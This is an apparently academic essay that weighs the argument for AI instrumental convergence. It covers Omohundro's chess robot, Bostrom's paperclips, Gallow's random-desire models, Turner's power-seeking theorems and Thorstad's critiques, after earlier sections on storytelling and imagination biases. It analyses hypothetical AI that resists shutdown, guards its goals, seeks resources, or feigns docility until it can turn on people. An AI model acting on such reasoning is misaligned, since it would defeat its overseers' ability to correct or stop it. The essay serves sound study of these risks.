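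Currie and Sterelny's *In defence of story-telling* makes a broader case for stories about the past. It begins with 78 medieval chessmen, most carved from walrus ivory, found on the Scottish island of Lewis in the early nineteenth century. In *Ivory Vikings*, Nancy Marie Brown suggests that an Icelandic woman called Margret the Adroit carved them. An Icelandic saga mentions Margret as a skilled carver of the early thirteenth century, and people have linked her with an ivory crozier found in a bishop's tomb, but no direct evidence connects her with the chessmen.

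Currie and Sterelny think that a guess like this is "idle" only if it doesn't help researchers find out whether it is true. One of their examples is the suggestion that sauropods, a group of giant dinosaurs, regulated their body temperature differently as they grew up. This would explain several puzzles, but nobody has yet followed it up. A more productive guess concerned how sauropods walked. Researchers built a computer simulation that relied on speculation about the animals' muscles, used it to predict how they moved, and found that fossil footprints matched the prediction. Until researchers had that prediction, the footprints had no obvious bearing on the question.

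Carol Cleland worried that a historical explanation that relies mainly on the coherence of its story is little better than a "just-so story". Currie and Sterelny reply that coherence is harder to achieve than this suggests. They discuss Krakatoa, the volcanic island where life had to start again after the eruption of 1883. A story about how life returned fails if plant-eaters arrive before plants, or if it includes a species that lived nowhere in the region, had no way to cross the sea, or couldn't have survived on the island.

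This is a good answer to anyone who thinks all stories about the past are equally easy to make up, but it doesn't show that only one story will pass. Many scholars think the chessmen came from Trondheim in Norway, which also had skilled carvers and a supply of walrus ivory. The facts that make Margret a possible carver are therefore little reason to favour her over a carver in Trondheim, just as a convenient train does little to single out the nephew if the other suspects had one too.

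### How imagining an outcome affects people's estimates

When the detective finds a train before the doctor has reported, she should leave H at 0.2. Experiments suggest that this is hard to do. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. He reported in 1978 that people tended to think the victory they had imagined was more likely. In a second experiment, students who had imagined a good season for the University of Pittsburgh's football team were more inclined to expect an invitation to a major end-of-season game than those who had imagined a bad season.

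Imagining an outcome can justify thinking it more likely if doing so reveals a possibility that the person had doubted or overlooked. The detective's estimate of a death before noon rose from 0.24 to 0.32 for this reason. But in 1976 everyone already knew that either candidate could win. Carroll also chose which outcome each group imagined, so the two groups had the same evidence about the election, and at least one of them was wrong to change its estimate.

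Explaining an outcome has a similar effect. In 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues gave people a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain an event in the patient's later life, such as a suicide. Explaining the event made it seem more likely to them, even when they knew from the start that it was hypothetical. Derek Koehler, who reviewed this research in 1991, proposed that people who explain or imagine an outcome temporarily treat it as true and look at the evidence from that point of view. They then find it hard to set that assumption aside when they estimate the outcome's probability. If he is right, scope tests risk making a theory seem more probable than it should, because people have to suppose that the theory is true to work out what it could explain.

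Imagining an outcome doesn't always make it seem more likely. Before a televised debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale in October 1984, Ariel Levi and John Pryor asked people to imagine one of the candidates winning. They reported in 1987 that imagining reasons why a candidate might win changed people's estimates of his chances, but imagining only the result did not. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a disease. Students who read about symptoms that were easy to imagine thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who read about vague symptoms that were hard to imagine thought they were less likely to. This second result is a reason to be careful with Leibniz's mill, where the visitor's failure to picture how machinery could perceive is supposed to show that it couldn't.

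Detail can mislead people too. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 participants in a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the probability of events in the following year. One group considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another considered a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The two events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both do. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both. The invasion gave the second group a reason why relations might break down, which the first group may not have thought of.

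Nobody in that experiment saw both descriptions. In their 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman also described a woman called Linda, who had been a politically active philosophy student, and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85 per cent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some critics say people take "bank teller" here to mean one who isn't a feminist. Asking about numbers of people rather than probabilities can reduce this kind of mistake, and in Tversky and Kahneman's problem about heart attacks, the share who made it fell from 65 to 25 per cent. In a 2021 replication, Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues found that neither clearer wording nor questions about frequencies got rid of the mistake entirely.

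The best remedy so far seems to be imagining an alternative as well. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people who had explained one outcome made less biased estimates if they then explained a plausible alternative. The detective could imagine another suspect going to the house in as much detail as she imagined the nephew going there. She needs to consider the other suspects anyway to estimate how probable a death before noon would be if the nephew were innocent.

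## Sorting the claims in the argument for instrumental convergence

Most discussions of instrumental convergence start from an imagined machine, either a robot that plays chess or a superintelligence that makes paperclips. Some writers use these machines only to show that a certain kind of AI is possible, while others use them in arguments that advanced AI will probably kill everyone.

### Omohundro's chess robot

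The robot comes from the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), who argued that it will be dangerous unless someone designs it very carefully. Without special precautions, he wrote, it will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for other people's safety. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk about the paper, compares the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". His argument about the off switch runs as follows:

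1. The robot's only goal is to play good chess.
2. It takes whatever action is most likely to achieve its goal.
3. If somebody turns it off, it will play no more chess.
4. So it will try to stop anyone from turning it off.

Step 4 needs more than the story supplies. The robot has to know what the switch does and be able to protect it, and resisting has to be its best option. Suppose that it expects to play another 1,000 games before it wears out. Its owner wants to turn it off for the night, which will cost it 50 games. If it resists and she notices, she will scrap it. Giving in leaves it with 950 games. If p is the probability that she notices, resisting gives it an average of

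1,000 × (1 − p)

games, which is more than 950 only if p is less than 0.05. But if she means to turn it off for good, giving in leaves it with no games at all, so it should resist if that has any chance of working.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives a shorter version. If your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play once you are turned off, then "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". He says his nine-year-old nephew easily understands this. But "should" makes a weaker target claim than the "will" of the 2008 paper. The nephew can work out just by thinking what the robot has reason to do, but not whether a robot that somebody actually builds will fit step 2. The "will" is also conditional. Bostrom points out that Omohundro defined his "drives" as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

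Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the options its programmers gave it to search. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which search only through chess moves. Stopping someone from unplugging the computer is not a chess move, so more computing power only makes these programs better at chess. But Omohundro stipulated that his robot pursues its goal by acting in the world. The objection shows that ordinary chess programs differ from his robot, and leaves open whether other AI systems do too.

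### Bostrom's paperclips

Bostrom had already introduced the paperclips in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He thought it "perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as it can, and to resist any attempt to change that goal. He also said that a well-meaning team of programmers could create such a machine by mistake, and that it would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

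Bostrom uses the same reasoning in that paper to reassure readers. He argues that a superintelligence that starts with a friendly top goal won't get rid of it, because becoming unfriendly would make that goal less likely to be achieved. He even concluded that building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, seemed to minimise the overall risk. So an agent's tendency to protect its goals is dangerous or helpful depending on the goals.

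Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* explains that making paperclips was chosen as the example partly because people are very unlikely to give an AI that goal, though people sometimes object to the example for the same reason. The goal also seems harmless and stirs no strong feelings, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

When Bostrom stated the general thesis in 2012, he took the usefulness of certain means as "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

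Bostrom argues that even a modest goal could lead an agent to seek unlimited resources. An agent that wants to make only 32 paperclips can, once it has made them, use more resources to check that there really are 32, and then check again. If it starts out 99 per cent sure and each check halves its remaining doubt, the checks add 0.5 percentage points to its confidence, then 0.25, then 0.125, and so on. The gains never reach zero, so if checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it will never stop. Bostrom does state the condition that checking has no downside, and a lot depends on it. If each check is as bad for the agent as losing 0.1 percentage points of its chance of success, it will stop after three.

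In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow describes a superintelligence called Sia who wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to invent new technology or hoard resources would delay the milk, and so work against her goal.

Bostrom mentions exceptions himself. An agent without technology that makes resources easy to acquire may find that more of them aren't worth the effort, and software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. Even intelligence isn't always worth having. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

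### Four claims

The argument people build on these cases contains at least four claims. "Power" here means anything that helps an agent get what it wants, such as money, computers or control over its own off switch.

- *Possibility*: some possible agent would seek power as a means to its final goal.
- *Convergence*: agents with most final goals would have reason to seek power.
- *Design*: the AI systems that people build will be agents of this kind.
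- *Forecast*: those systems will in fact gain dangerous power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly divides the argument into three claims. The first is that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. The third, which is much stronger, is that they are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The table also applies Lennox's distinction by showing which claims the imagined machines can test. This application is an inference from the texts, not an established position.

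| Claim | Role of the imagined machines | Omohundro | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | They test it | Asserts it | Asserts it |
| Convergence | They illustrate it | Asserts it for "almost all goals" | Asserts it for "a wide range" of goals |
| Design | They leave it open | Asserts it, unless designers take precautions | Says that a mistake could produce such a system |
| Forecast | They leave it open | Says that such systems will try, not that they will succeed | Suggests it in 2014, with hedges |

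The possibility claim passes its scope test if a superintelligence could have a goal as pointless as making paperclips. Bostrom argues that it could, because more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis*, and it implies that a superintelligence wouldn't have to be too wise for such a goal. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will happen on a Tuesday. This may be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning and prediction, which is roughly what Bostrom means by intelligence. That seems enough to establish the possibility claim, though it doesn't tell us how likely anyone is to build such an agent.

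A thought experiment about one machine can't show that *most* goals give an agent reason to seek power, but readers can repeat it with other goals. The argument about the off switch works as well for counting sand as for chess. It fails for the milk, and fails completely if Sia's only goal is to end her own existence. Judging whether such failures are rare requires a way to count an unlimited number of possible goals, which mathematical models of power-seeking try to provide.

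The convergence claim also has a weaker reading, that something would be valuable to have, and a stronger one, that it would be rational to pursue. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. This is a problem for Bostrom's thesis, which uses the word "implying" to move from the weaker claim to the stronger one. Thorstad makes a related point about robbing a bank. He could use the money, but he wouldn't do it tomorrow even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about fairness, the rule of law and other people.

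Some people answer that acquiring power would cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the superintelligence's costs are low is assuming something about what it wants. He seems only partly right. For a great many goals, a more capable agent can usually get a computer faster and with less risk of failure. But if the agent objects to theft, greater ability won't make it object any less.

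The stories about the robot and the paperclips can't test the design claim because they assume from the start that the machine has one goal and pursues it by any means available. They don't settle the forecast either, since whether a machine gains dangerous power also depends on what people and other machines do to stop it.

Thorstad sets out a version of the whole argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which shows how much has to be added. It has six premises about the world by 2070:

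1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems with the goals we intend than systems that have other goals but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems with unintended goals will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
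6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad says leading arguments for premises 3 and 4 appeal to instrumental convergence. The other premises need separate support, so someone could be certain of the convergence claim and still give the forecast a low probability. In 2021 Carlsmith multiplied his own probabilities for the six premises and got about 5 per cent. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

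Some evidence supports premise 3. Thorstad mentions a simple agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. But he points out that a goal can be wrong without being dangerous, as it would be if an AI cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. It also matters how much power a system would seek, since hoping to receive a salary every month, as Thorstad does, is very different from wanting to rule the world.

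Writers differ most over the forecast. Gallow quotes Yudkowsky's 2023 statement that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI in anything like current circumstances, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth will die. Bostrom was more cautious in 2014, writing that we can begin to see the outlines of an argument for fearing this "default outcome". Gallow notes that Bostrom never set out the argument in full.

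### Whether the theory rules anything out

Omohundro did argue for the design claim. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, wasting time and energy. Omohundro appeals to a theorem in economics, which he takes to show that an agent can avoid all such weaknesses only if it behaves as if it were maximising *expected utility*, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He thinks an AI able to improve itself would look for these weaknesses and remove them, including ones nobody has exploited yet. So whatever the AI was like at first, it would come to resemble the rational agent in step 2 of the chess argument.

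Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that any behaviour at all maximises *some* utility function. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let h be a complete history of the robot and its surroundings, and define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is what the robot would do, and 0 otherwise

The robot maximises U perfectly by twitching. It has no use for money or computers, and it will twitch until someone unplugs it. If the agent that travels in circles values the journeys themselves, it isn't wasting anything, and we can describe it as maximising utility too. So the statement that an AI will maximise expected utility doesn't by itself rule out any behaviour, and we can't derive a desire for power from it.

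This objection succeeds against the bare theory, which can be made to fit any outcome, as the adaptationists' stories could. But the theory does rule things out once we add a claim about what the AI wants. Suppose a robot wants to play as many games of chess as possible, knows that its owner is about to turn it off for good, and could stop her at no risk. If it maximises expected utility, it won't sit still. The convergence argument therefore depends on AI systems having goals about what happens in the world, such as how many games they play, and not just about which movements they make. Shah argues that the theorem doesn't supply this assumption, though he thought people might still build systems with such goals because such systems would be useful.

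### What Ngo asked Yudkowsky

In the transcript of a 2021 discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asks whether successful predictions in economics are important evidence for expected utility theory, or whether the theory has shown its predictive power in some other way. Yudkowsky answers that the Apollo space programme is much deeper evidence. Evolution shaped human brains for life on the savannah, and the same brains later got people to the moon. He thinks human planning extends to new situations because the pattern behind it is simple, and that a simple pattern can carry over even when the old and new situations have little in common.

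The moon landings can support a theory even though they are old evidence. They show that a capacity shaped in one setting can achieve surprising things in another. But many people who have never heard of utility functions would say the same about human intelligence, so it's unclear how much the landings support this theory in particular.

Ngo's more effective challenge concerns one of Yudkowsky's earlier arguments. Around 2008, Yudkowsky had argued that AI could become extremely powerful through *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI improves its own design and uses its greater ability to improve it further. Since then, AI has made great progress because researchers trained systems with far more computing power. Yudkowsky accepts that he failed to foresee this, but says his arguments about self-improvement aren't false as a result, because other things were also true and happened first.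 He considers choosing the wrong subject a very different mistake from reasoning wrongly about the right one.

Ngo replies that anyone who uses such an argument to forecast the future also assumes that nothing else will make the argument irrelevant. If something does, the forecast fails even though the argument was correct. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that people should learn to state the assumption openly. Ngo thinks Yudkowsky's argument for human extinction needs the same assumption. He seems right, because something nobody has thought of could make the forecast false even if the convergence claim is true. Yudkowsky accepts that another surprising revolution in AI may well come first, but thinks it unreasonable to count on one that happens to solve the problem.

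Later in the conversation, Yudkowsky gave addition as an example of a similarly deep theory. Nobody demands advance predictions from addition. If you pour a litre of alcohol into a litre of water, you get less than two litres, because the volumes of these liquids don't add up in the ordinary way. This doesn't refute addition. Similarly, if an AI calmly let people turn it off, this would suggest that it didn't have the kind of goal the argument assumes, or didn't pursue it in the assumed way, but it wouldn't refute expected utility theory. The comparison makes the theory harder to refute, but it also means that someone has to check whether the theory applies to real AI systems before using it to forecast what they will do.

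Yudkowsky does give some weight to advance predictions. In another conversation with Ngo, he counts GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as some evidence for the views of the AI researcher Dario Amodei, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction about it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks the claim may be of limited use for predicting what agents will do. Without knowing an agent's goals, we can't always say which of its options would give it more power. For example, a fortune and a good reputation each make some things possible that the other doesn't. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

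### Reasoning before the evidence exists

Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, gives a reason to study imagined AI systems rather than wait until we can observe dangerous ones. Making AI systems larger is often enough to give them abilities that nobody designed, so someone who only extends current trends will miss some of what is coming. He recommends using thought experiments as one guide to future systems, together with existing AI systems and what we know about humans. Each has limitations, so he advises against relying on any one alone.

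In a 2022 paper, Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann defend what they call pre-formal conjectures, claims about future AI that nobody can yet state with full precision. They accept that such claims call for caution. But AI is advancing quickly, and they think people who wait for a precise theory may have too little time to prepare.

This doesn't conflict with the questions Ngo put to Yudkowsky. A shipping company should buy lifeboats even if it thinks its ship will probably stay afloat, and imagining a shipwreck can help it decide how many to buy. But the imagined shipwreck isn't evidence that the ship will sink. Similarly, the chess robot is a good reason to investigate whether AI systems will resist when people try to turn them off, but it doesn't show whether they will.

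### Dogs instead of wolves

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition between AI systems would work like natural selection and favour selfish ones. In response, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich proposed a scenario in which AI development resembles the domestication of animals. They point out that breeders choose which animals reproduce and often choose the docile ones, which is how people turned wolves into dogs. If developers keep the AI systems that obey them and discard the rest, even fierce competition between companies needn't produce systems that want to dominate anyone.

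Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* makes a similar objection to instrumental convergence itself. HAL is the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. According to the article, people who expect real AI systems to behave like HAL compare them too closely to evolved animals. Properly designed systems have conditional goals that people control from outside, so they need not develop any ambition to survive.

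The point about evolution doesn't answer Omohundro or Bostrom, because the chess robot has no evolutionary past and its reason to protect its off switch comes entirely from its goal of playing chess. Even a well-bred dog can learn to open the cupboard where its owner keeps the food. The domestication scenario does count against the design claim, because it describes a way people could end up with AI systems that don't seek much power. Bostrom allows for this, saying that if designers can reliably give a superintelligence the goal they choose, we can predict that it will pursue that goal.

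But breeders can select only for what they can observe. Unlike a dog, a sufficiently capable AI might know that it was being selected and pretend to be gentle for years. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi and cooperates with people for as long as this helps. It would turn on them as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity, but until then a developer who judged it by its behaviour would find it perfectly tame. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

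## Checking the argument with formal models

The chess robot has a reason to guard its off switch, while Sia has no reason to hoard resources on her way to buy milk. We can't learn which kind of goal is more common from more stories of either kind. We might learn it from a formal model, because whoever builds it has to write down which goals are possible, how to count them and what the agent can do. Anyone can then check whether the conclusion follows, but the assumptions may still be false. Jenkin's sums about the million animals were roughly right, but he wrongly assumed that animals inherit traits by blending.

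### A robot with two doors

Suppose a robot must go through one of two doors and can't come back. If it goes through the left door, someone will switch it off for good. The right door leads to three rooms, and the robot can stay forever in whichever it prefers. We know nothing about its final goal, so it might even want to be off. We therefore assign each of the four outcomes a number for how much the robot wants it, drawn independently from the same distribution.

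Each number is equally likely to be the highest. Three of the four belong to rooms behind the right door, so the robot goes right with a probability of 3/4. If there are k rooms, the probability is

k/(k + 1)

or 75 per cent for 3 rooms and 90 per cent for 9. Nothing in the model gives the robot a wish to survive. It usually avoids the off switch because there is only one way to be off and there are several ways to be on.

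The result therefore depends on how we count outcomes. If the robot doesn't care which room it is in, the rooms all get the same number and count as one outcome, so the probability is 50 per cent even if there are a thousand rooms. If it values the rooms similarly but not identically, the probability falls somewhere in between.

It also matters what the right door costs. Suppose that the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the right door is so heavy that opening it costs the robot 0.3. For a cost c, the probability that it goes right is

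1 − c − (1 − cᵏ⁺¹)/(k + 1)

| Rooms behind the right door | Goes right, no cost | Goes right, cost of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 45% |
| 9 | 90% | 60% |
| 99 | 99% | 69% |

The last column never exceeds 70 per cent, however many rooms there are, because in 30 per cent of cases the robot values being off at more than 0.7. In those cases, even a perfect room isn't worth the effort.

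### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a much more general result of this kind. It uses *Markov decision processes*, a standard way to model an agent that makes one choice after another. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent has a finite number of actions. The chance of reaching each next state depends only on the present state and the action. A *reward function* gives every state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At 0 only the next step counts, and near 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present. The agent knows how its world works and always acts optimally for its reward function.

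Turner and colleagues define what "most" reward functions favour without assuming how likely each one is. They take any reward function and list every different one that can be made by rearranging its numbers among the states. Suppose that the two-door robot's four outcomes have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to arrange these numbers. Being off gets the 4 in six of them, and a room gets it in the other 18. "Most" reward functions favour an action over its rival if, whatever numbers we start with, at least as many arrangements favour the action as favour the rival.

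The main theorem concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future, so rewards it collects only on the way don't count. Its long-run outcomes are the states where it could stay and the cycles it could repeat. Suppose that one set of these outcomes contains a copy of another, which means that swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Suppose also that the remaining outcomes worth considering share no states with either set. Then at least as many arrangements of the rewards make only the larger set optimal as make only the smaller set optimal.

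Many models treat shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could also stay forever in some other state, we can swap the two, and the theorem implies that the agent will tend to end up outside shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the game Pac-Man. Moving straight into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while other moves keep thousands of long-run outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore make it best to avoid the ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

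The same result implies that a robot that can idle anywhere in a room will tend not to settle at the exact centre. It tends to avoid both the centre and shutdown because each is only one of many states it could end up in.

The guarantee is also weaker than the 75 per cent in the two-door example. The theorem shows only that the larger set of outcomes is at least as likely to be chosen as the smaller one, and Turner and colleagues leave open whether the margin grows when there are a million ways to match up the outcomes. The result also depends on the agent's patience. If the two-door robot looks only one step ahead, it is as likely to go left as right, because each door leads to one next state. Another of their theorems holds for every discount rate, but only if each possible future after one action matches a possible future after the other, step by step.

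They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted. R(s) is the reward of s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. The fraction turns the total into a reward per step, and the average is taken over a range of reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. For a very patient agent, a hall that leads to three permanent rooms has a power of 3/4, the average value of the highest of three draws. But if the range contains only a reward function that rewards shutdown, shutdown has the most power.

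An agent that always seeks power in this sense may be acting against its goal. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, but the second move has a 2/3 probability of being best. Similarly, suppose a traveller wants to reach one of three villages. A distant junction has roads to all three, while a nearer turning leads directly to two of them. The junction offers more power, but if each village is equally likely to be the destination, it is a detour two times out of three.

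The theorem supports the convergence claim that agents with most goals have reason to seek power. It even supports the stronger reading, since it concerns what an agent would do best to pursue and not just what would be useful to have. But the proof covers only avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. The paper conjectures that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and it acknowledges that there is not yet a formal understanding of when or why agents that seek power would take it from anyone else.

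The theorem gives little support to the design claim or the forecast, because agents in real tasks can't observe much of the world and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the approach to *retargetable* decision-makers, which would pursue different outcomes if someone changed a setting such as the reward function. These needn't be optimal, so the results cover many more agents, but Turner and Tadepalli only speculate that trained AI systems are retargetable in this way.

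### Sia's random desires

Gallow finds less convergence. For the sake of argument, he grants that Sia will have desires and that, unless someone designs them carefully, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. Each possible history of the world is assigned a number that measures how well it satisfies her desires. Before we know anything about her, the expected number for every history is μ, and each number is as likely to be above μ as below it. The numbers for different histories are independent of each other.

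In a single choice between any two acts, Sia is then as likely to prefer one as the other. If her desires were reversed, so that a history 5 above μ was instead 5 below it, her preference would reverse too, and the reversed desires are exactly as probable as the originals. So if she has to choose between protecting her off switch and leaving it alone, she is equally likely to prefer either.

With three acts, the chances of being best can differ. Suppose two acts have certain outcomes and the third is a lottery over so many outcomes that its average value is almost sure to be close to μ. The lottery is best only if both certain outcomes fall below μ, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. That leaves 3/8 for each of the other acts. Gallow proves, for normally distributed desires, that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. He also proves that with n acts, each has a probability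 of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being best, so the lottery's chance here is the lowest possible.

He finds two more biases when Sia makes several choices in a row, and both resemble the two-door case. Suppose that ten prizes appear, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. She takes the first only if it is her favourite, so she waits with probability 9/10. In general, she is biased towards choices that allow more choices later.

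She is also often biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose that if she keeps them, she will choose between a and b, and if she changes them, her new desires will make her choose a. She then compares one history in which her desires change with the better of two in which they don't. If the values of all three histories come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

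Gallow finds no such bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list (survival, better thinking, technology and resources). Sia may leave more to chance by improving her own mind, because she can't tell in advance what a cleverer version of herself would choose. A bias towards having more choices is also not the same as a bias towards survival. Suppose she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Roulette opens up more possible choices, so with random desires she is more likely to play.

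He concludes that these biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's conclusion that superintelligence is likely to lead to catastrophe. A world without people might give Sia fewer choices, since other agents force decisions on her, and trying to remove them might leave a lot to chance, because the outcome would depend on how they fought back. Also, an act can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone who picks a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will almost certainly pick neither.

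His results support the convergence claim for keeping goals and keeping options open, and weaken it for the other items. They don't test the design claim, because he assumes random desires at the start.

In 2025, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler disputed even the claim about keeping goals, raising a "timing problem". Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. If an agent gives up its goal at noon, it no longer has that goal in the afternoon, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This seems right if the goal simply lapses, but less convincing if somebody offers at eleven o'clock to replace it at noon. The agent still wants paperclips when it has to answer, and accepting would be a poor way to get them. Gallow models a decision of this second kind, so the timing problem does little to undermine his result.

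### Acts that help later

Gallow's negative results have a gap because they cover single choices, while Bostrom's thesis is about getting into a better position to achieve a goal later. The result about pairs of acts also applies to complete plans, but it still only compares one plan with another. For the two-door robot, "go right and stay in the first room" is exactly as likely to be better than "go left" as to be worse, and the same is true of the second and third rooms. Yet the robot goes right three times in four. To find out whether agents will tend to acquire technology, we need to know how often the best plan begins with acquiring it.

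The bias towards more choices partly fills this gap, because technology often makes more things possible. But technology can help even when the number of choices stays the same. Suppose Sia has ten days to travel. She can walk for all ten, or spend a day getting a car and drive for nine. Either way, she can choose between a thousand destinations. The ones she can walk to are all in one county, while the ones she can drive to are spread over a continent. If she values similar places similarly, the thousand within walking distance amount to only a few different outcomes, and her favourite place is more likely to be one she needs the car to reach.

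Gallow's third assumption excludes this effect, since it makes the value of each history independent of the value of every similar one. The reply seems right to reject that assumption for agents whose goals concern the world around them. But the reply doesn't establish the opposite conclusion, because the car might break down, and by Gallow's results a plan that leaves more to chance is less likely to be best. Which effect is stronger depends on the journey. So Gallow has shown that rationality and random desires aren't enough to make agents seek technology or resources, but not that agents in a world like ours would have no tendency to seek them.

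### From a theorem to a danger

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that theorems of this kind give little support to the claim that AI will disempower humanity. One reason is that they prove a tendency to resist shutdown, which doesn't show that an agent intends to take over the world or would go that far to avoid being shut down. The tendency would matter a great deal if the agent did intend to take over.

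Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers. He discusses an earlier model that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015. They divide a universe into regions full of bits. An agent gains a unit of energy by scrambling a 1 and can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible but values them more in some regions than in others. If a 1 is worth 1 point in the region where people live and 3 points elsewhere, the agent gains 2 points whenever it destroys a 1 in the human region and makes one elsewhere, so it will strip the human region.

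But if the designers set the human region at 3 points and everywhere else at 1, the same agent will bring resources into the human region. Thorstad says that the designers would naturally give that region a high value and could easily do so. He is right that the model gives no reason to expect a low value. It is less clear that setting a high one would be easy in practice, because people usually can't write an AI system's values into it as a list of numbers. That difficulty is a large part of the design claim.

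He says the models also leave out morality. His example is an agent that could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. A good agent values helping most. If we rearrange its four values in every possible way, helping comes first in only a quarter of the arrangements. Nobody would conclude that the agent will probably harm her, because the number of wicked things someone could do is no evidence that they will do one.

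Another objection is that the models treat agents as clever enough to defeat humanity, but represent their minds with simple forms of *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards. This seems weaker than the point about morality, because the reward function in Turner and colleagues' theorem only ranks outcomes, and an agent with sophisticated reasons can have a ranking too if the model describes the states in enough detail. However, a sophisticated agent's ranking is unlikely to look random.

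Thorstad makes his best point about counting with a variation called the Dreamland Problem. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent does things like counting sheep and can move freely between states but never leave the network. If the two-door robot's off state becomes nine such states, nine of the twelve outcomes lie behind the left door, and the robot now goes left three times out of four.

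A defender of the theorem could say that a sensible agent would see little difference between the nine dreams. But the argument that agents avoid shutdown depended on counting states without asking what they are like, and this reply gives up that method. The defender could instead accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, but then we could easily remedy the danger by offering them Dreamland.

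The first answer seems better, and for some goals the convergence claim doesn't need the count. Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips or prove theorems. It makes no progress while it is off or counting sheep, so it has a reason to avoid both, however many kinds of sheep there are. This assumes that the agent's goal requires it to keep working. Thorstad's objections are much stronger against the attempt to derive the design claim and the forecast from the theorems.

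### What should we count?

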